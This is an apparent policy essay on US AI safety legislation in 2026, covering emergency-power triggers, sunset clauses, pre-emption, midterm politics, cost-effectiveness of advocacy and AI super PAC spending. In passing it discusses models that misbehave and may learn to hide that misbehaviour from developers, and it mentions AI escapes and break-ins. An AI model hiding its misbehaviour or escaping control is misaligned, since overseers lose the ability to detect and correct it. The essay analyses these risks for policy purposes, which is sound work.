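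Legislators can create a power in advance that applies only after a model reaches a set capability or a serious incident occurs. This lets them finish the slow process of voting before the danger arrives, and companies may resist less because the power affects them little at first. But legislators must define the trigger before they have seen the danger, and somebody has to notice when a model reaches it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers every frontier developer. But only the verifiers hired by the largest ones, perhaps five companies, would have to alert the commerce secretary, so a dangerous model at a smaller company could go unnoticed.

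Legislators could also put the basic duty in a statute and let an agency update the details. Bullock notes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a very general safety framework, and California has no realistic way to demand more. An agency that could set minimum standards could require more without another vote.

Delegation has its own delays and risks. The Commerce Department hadn't finished Biden's reporting rule after almost 15 months, so the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadlines look ambitious. The commerce secretary could dismiss the official in charge at any time, and the bill provides no money for the office. The official could raise the computation threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to build dangerous models with less computation, so the law could cover fewer of those models over time.

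Sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, make it easier to vote for an untested rule, but they also let opponents remove it by doing nothing. A safety duty that ends three years from now has a 22% chance of expiring before the danger arrives if the average wait is two years, and a 74% chance if it is ten. The June draft put sunsets on both its safety duties and its pre-emption of state law. A sunset suits pre-emption better, because states regain their power if Congress fails to act.

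A minimum federal standard lets Congress act on what both parties already accept while states experiment with stricter rules. Developers get less uniformity than they want, and courts may have to decide which law is "more protective." For example, one law might require a brief report within 24 hours and another a detailed report within 72. Congress could avoid that dispute by letting companies satisfy both laws with one report, filed in brief within 24 hours and completed within 72.

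### Mistakes made in haste and mistakes made by waiting

Freitas-Groff's findings should worry anyone who wants to pass a law quickly, because a badly drafted law may also last for decades. Bullock feared that the June draft would lock in a framework designed in 2026, since Congress has a much harder time passing AI laws than states do. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that writing perfect rules and never changing them won't work when the technology moves faster than the law.

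Haste can also concentrate power. Giving one official broad discretion is quicker than agreeing on detailed rules, but the official could use that discretion to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor. Commerce gave Anthropic no published criteria for getting its models back in June. Broad pre-emption would worsen the problem by taking authority from states that might object.

But waiting doesn't keep power dispersed. Bullock expects that without a new statute, the White House and the security agencies will deal with dangerous models case by case, as they did in June, under laws written for other purposes. Defeat can also last, since in Freitas-Groff's data, a policy that narrowly failed was much less likely to be in force decades later than one that narrowly passed. A defeat on AI is easier to reverse while the public is paying attention. California passed SB 53 only a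 year after the veto of SB 1047, though the new law was weaker.

Delay may also make evidence of misbehavior harder to collect. *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that today's models misbehave in ways that developers can often see. Training models against the misbehavior that developers detect may produce models that hide it better. A reporting duty that begins in 2029 could then collect fewer warnings about more dangerous systems. The article doesn't measure this effect, but it is plausible, and it would make early reporting more valuable than the same reporting later.

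Acting quickly is least risky when mistakes are easy to correct. If a reporting duty proves useless, legislators can repeal it, and companies will have wasted some staff time. But if Congress permanently blocks state laws and the federal replacement fails, states will no longer have the power to correct the mistake.

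## What additional policy work changes

Crowell & Moring lists at least three federal proposals that would require AI companies to report dangerous incidents: the FRONTIER Act and frameworks from Senator Maria Cantwell and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed. It also lists a House bill that would encourage voluntary reports of AI flaws. There were more than 600 AI bills in 47 states by September 2026, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). If a foundation now pays one more person to promote incident reporting, much of what follows would probably have happened anyway.

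### Four ways to help a bill

Extra work can raise a bill's chance of passing, make it take effect sooner, improve its text or help officials carry it out. The formula for marginal effect allows a rough comparison of these changes. For a bill that has a 50% chance of passing and would remove 5% of the risk if passed, the four changes in the table have the same marginal effect.

| Work | Change |
|---|---|
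| Persuading legislators | The chance of passage rises from 50% to 52% |
| Speeding up the process | The law starts about four weeks sooner if danger takes two years to arrive on average, or nearly five months sooner if it takes ten |
| Improving the text | The law would remove 5.2% of the risk |
| Helping officials after passage | The law removes 5.1% of the risk |

Small improvements to a likely law are therefore worth a lot. For example, a clearer definition of an incident could have made SB 53's whole reporting duty more useful. A drafter would have to make a bill with only a 10% chance of passing remove 6% of the risk to match the same two points of probability.

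All these gains are smaller when other people are already doing similar work. Suppose each person who reviews a bill has a 30% chance of spotting a serious flaw, independently of the others. The first reviewer adds 30 percentage points to the chance that somebody spots it, but the fifth adds only about 7. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so the fifth may add even less, unless she knows something the others don't, such as how an emergency office handles calls at night.

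### Policy windows

Drafting can seem pointless for years and then suddenly matter. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people working on US health and transportation policy. He described three "streams" that run largely separately:

- problems, which officials notice through a disaster, a statistic or complaints;
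- policies, which specialists develop, often long before anyone in power wants them;
- politics, which changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups.

A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to get a proposal adopted. The people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs then attach a ready proposal to the problem. They have to act quickly, because windows close when attention moves on or when officials feel they have done enough. Some windows open on a schedule, as when a law expires, but others open unpredictably, as with the 2026 break-ins.

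California fits this account fairly well. Governor Newsom's September 2026 order returned to the outside audits and emergency shutdowns in SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. His agencies were able to publish their recommendations two months later partly because legislators had already debated a detailed text.

Only part of SB 1047 was revived. Christabel Randolph of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, quoted in UA.News' *Newsom orders study of AI kill switches*, pointed out that the bill had also required safeguards before training began.

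The influence of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on SB 53 is easier to trace. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the report first set out the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 follows, and that SB 53 then inspired the New York and Illinois frameworks. Wiener introduced SB 53 five months before the final report came out, so the final report could have influenced later drafts but not his decision to try again.

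These cases support drafting before a crisis, but they can't show how much any one group contributed. The power to switch off a rogue system is an obvious idea after an escape, and members of Congress proposed similar powers in the same year. Ya Libnan reports that leading developers were already working toward a kill switch. Nobody can know whether California's proposals would have come later or been worse without SB 1047. The example was also chosen in hindsight because it succeeded. A fairer test would count how many of the AI safety bills that failed in 2023 and 2024 later came back.

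A ready proposal can also be the wrong one. Shutdown powers, for example, probably wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face attack. Someone who has spent two years on a bill has a strong incentive to see each new crisis as a reason to pass it.

### Congress after the midterms

The elections of November 3, 2026 created an opportunity for policy work at a time known in advance. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. From January, Democrats will control the committees and be able to issue subpoenas.

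Passing laws will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and no Democrat defected, that would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. President Trump opposes broad limits on AI and has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence," according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

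The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could help find some of those votes. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026), as is one of its three co-chairs, Nathaniel Moran. The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills, connect congressional offices with outside experts and arrange briefings after serious incidents (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus*, 2026). Its members may struggle to agree on a bill, since they include Obernolte, who wants to override some state laws, and Greg Casar, who introduced a ban on superintelligence.

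Democrats are divided too. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election cycle, and that chip controls and children's online safety have the best chance. But Congress can investigate without the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

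Exit polls show widespread concern, though not specifically about catastrophe. In NBC's poll, which asked about AI and data centers together, 56% of voters called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that 41 local measures to restrict data centers were on the ballot, and voters sided with the industry on only one. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by blocking a data center, without regulating frontier models.

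On a more relevant question, a CNBC survey found that 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes rules, while 32% wanted development to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

### Whether public concern makes extra work more valuable

Public concern can make a bill that once seemed hopeless worth working on. It also attracts so many other people to the bill that one more may hardly matter. Which effect is larger depends partly on how likely the bill already is to pass. If a month of advocacy multiplied the odds of passage by 1.1, it would add 0.9 percentage points to a bill with a 10% chance, 2.4 points to one with a 50% chance and 0.8 points to one with a 90% chance.

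A comprehensive federal safety law is still unlikely, so public concern probably makes advocacy for it more valuable. California's current governor supports wider incident reporting, and his successor has promised to work on AI legislation, so more campaigning there would probably add little. Carefully defining "loss of control" could still make a large difference.

Concern about AI also creates a need for people who can check what each new bill would require of a developer, and few people can do that work. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports plans for many such bills. Rushed offices may welcome the help, or they may ignore another memo among dozens. The midterms probably made it less valuable to tell politicians that AI is dangerous and more valuable to give them usable bill text.

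### Estimates of cost-effectiveness

Some of the most detailed public estimates concern Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, estimated that about $85,000 to $105,000 in donations would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. Neyman also assumed that a win would cut existential risk by two basis points, or 0.02 percentage points. One reader calculated a cost of $4 million to $5 million per basis point and compared it with $100 million, a threshold the reader had seen for a good bet.

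In the model described in *Epistemic Spot Check* (Dickens, 2025), donations pay for advertising, advertising wins votes, and the votes matter if the election is close. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the margin will be under 5,000 votes in either direction, with every margin in that range equally likely. One extra vote then raises the chance of winning by 0.2/10,000, or 0.002 percentage points, and five votes raise it by 0.01 points.

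Neyman reached a similar figure in his *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). He estimated that $3,500 would win about five votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 points. A reader of the *Update* noticed that this was only about a quarter of the effect Neyman had estimated in October. If the assumed benefit of a win stayed the same, the cost per basis point would rise to about $17 million.

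The benefit of a win is much less certain than the price of a vote. At the later price, donating would clear the $100 million bar only if electing Bores reduced risk by more than about a third of a basis point. He would have been one of 435 House members, and no election result could show whether electing him would reduce risk by that much. Neyman invited arguments against donating because he suspected that people would be more reluctant to share them.

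Bores lost the June primary by 35% to 39%. One loss doesn't refute Neyman's probability estimate, but the spending shows that it doesn't extend to large sums. UA.News reports that an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting Bores and an industry group spent $8.3 million against him. At Neyman's original price, $15 million would have raised his chance of winning by more than 140 percentage points. Each additional dollar has less effect, and opponents can respond with their own spending.

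Such estimates also go out of date quickly. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel notes that a group working mainly with one party may lose much of its expected effectiveness after an election. By contrast, the charity evaluator GiveWell can rely on studies that took longer to complete than most of the AI safety field has existed.

The work of analysts and drafters is even harder to evaluate, because no vote count links it to a result. A funder could ask for more direct evidence, such as a paragraph a legislator adopted or a procedure an agency now uses. It could also ask legislative staff what they would have done without the help, though they may be too polite to answer frankly.

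### What the industry has spent

Leading the Future is the largest network of AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. It supports faster AI development and national rules instead of differing state ones. NOTUS reports that in 2025 OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million.

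Totals for the AI industry vary because they measure different things. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports what Leading the Future said it had raised, and UA.News summarizes CNBC's count of election spending up to October 20. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* tracks contributions from the whole industry.

| What the source counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
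| Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates by April 2026 | More than $140 million | Axios |
| Election spending by the Leading the Future network | About $34 million | UA.News |
| Election spending by groups that want stronger safeguards | About $39 million | UA.News |
| Contributions from the AI industry to federal candidates and committees | More than $207 million | Citation Needed |

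The largest figure includes $42 million for Trump, whose donors may have given for reasons that have little to do with AI safety, and money for the Anthropic-backed groups that support regulation, so it is not a total for opposition to regulation. The election figures leave out lobbying. The groups that want stronger safeguards slightly outspent Leading the Future on elections, but Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in cash in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

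Win rates are weak evidence of what this money achieved, because backing likely winners produces a good record even if the money changes no votes. When CNBC counted, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, 25 of whom had won their primaries. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November.

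The money may work mainly as a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, argued that the group wanted to scare lawmakers away from AI safety altogether. If she is right, the money's main effect is to keep bills from being introduced, and those bills are very hard to count. Spending by industry-backed groups also made AI more visible to voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and Bores agreed.

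### Objections to investing in policy work

Political campaigning could make AI safety a Democratic cause. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes Leading the Future and has support from union members and AI safety researchers, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). If Republicans come to associate safety laws with Democrats, they may repeal those laws when they return to power. For example, raising a statute's repeal rate from 0.05 to 0.2 a year would reduce the chance that it is still in force when danger arrives by about a fifth if danger takes two years to arrive on average, and by half if it takes ten.

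Avoiding politics wouldn't prevent this, because the industry and both parties are already campaigning on AI. Funders can reduce the danger by supporting work with Republican offices and by keeping technical advice separate from election spending. The Senate's 60-vote rule also gives Democrats a practical reason to cooperate. Still, funding a group that only one party trusts is risky on all but the shortest timelines.

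Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Ya Libnan describes California as largely aligned with the developers it regulates, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its two laws on independent assessors. People also move between policy work and the companies. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined AI developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar at Anthropic and Dean Ball at OpenAI.

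A law can be strong even if AI companies support it. Anthropic backed a Massachusetts Senate bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months, while OpenAI supported a narrower version. SB 53 places most of its duties on large developers, so the usual fear that big firms will use regulation to burden small rivals is less relevant to it. A better test than company support is whether a law makes its supporters do anything they would otherwise avoid. Much of the expertise and campaign money comes from developers, so analysts who don't depend on them may be especially valuable.

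Some people worry that policy work takes talent away from technical safety research. A law requiring tests achieves little if nobody knows how to test for the danger, and good researchers may be mediocre at lobbying. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that one more early-career safety researcher does as much good each year as a few million dollars donated to effective charities. The estimate depends heavily on unknowns, including how much of the work somebody else would have done, so it isn't enough to decide between research and policy.

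In *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gap*, Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organizations. He argues that neither technical nor policy research reduces risk by itself, and found too little advocacy aimed at putting policies into practice. The 2026 break-ins have brought in more advocates, so his finding may be out of date. But government still needs technical people. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how staffing changes have affected the federal AI testing center and how cuts have weakened CISA. A researcher who joined either organization could use technical skills to make existing policies work.

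Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumption that AI will suddenly become dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that even powerful inventions spread slowly because organizations have to adapt to them, so AI's largest effects will probably take decades. They want policy to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from any kind of harm. They also warn that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards.

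An earlier essay argued that estimates of AI's existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. This is a serious problem for any claim about what it costs to reduce that risk by one basis point. It matters less when comparing two policies against the same danger, because the baseline risk cancels out. The comparison still depends on guesses about how much each policy would help and when the danger will arrive.

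The 2026 break-ins support parts of both views. The Hugging Face attack began in a test, so ordinary businesses' slow adoption of AI offered no protection. But better monitoring could have caught it, which supports the case for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor favor transparency and more technical expertise in government, both of which would also help if danger arrived suddenly.

The disagreement matters more for powers such as California's proposed cap on automated AI research. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an early cap could slow useful work and strengthen a few large companies, but on the shortest timelines a late cap would probably be useless.
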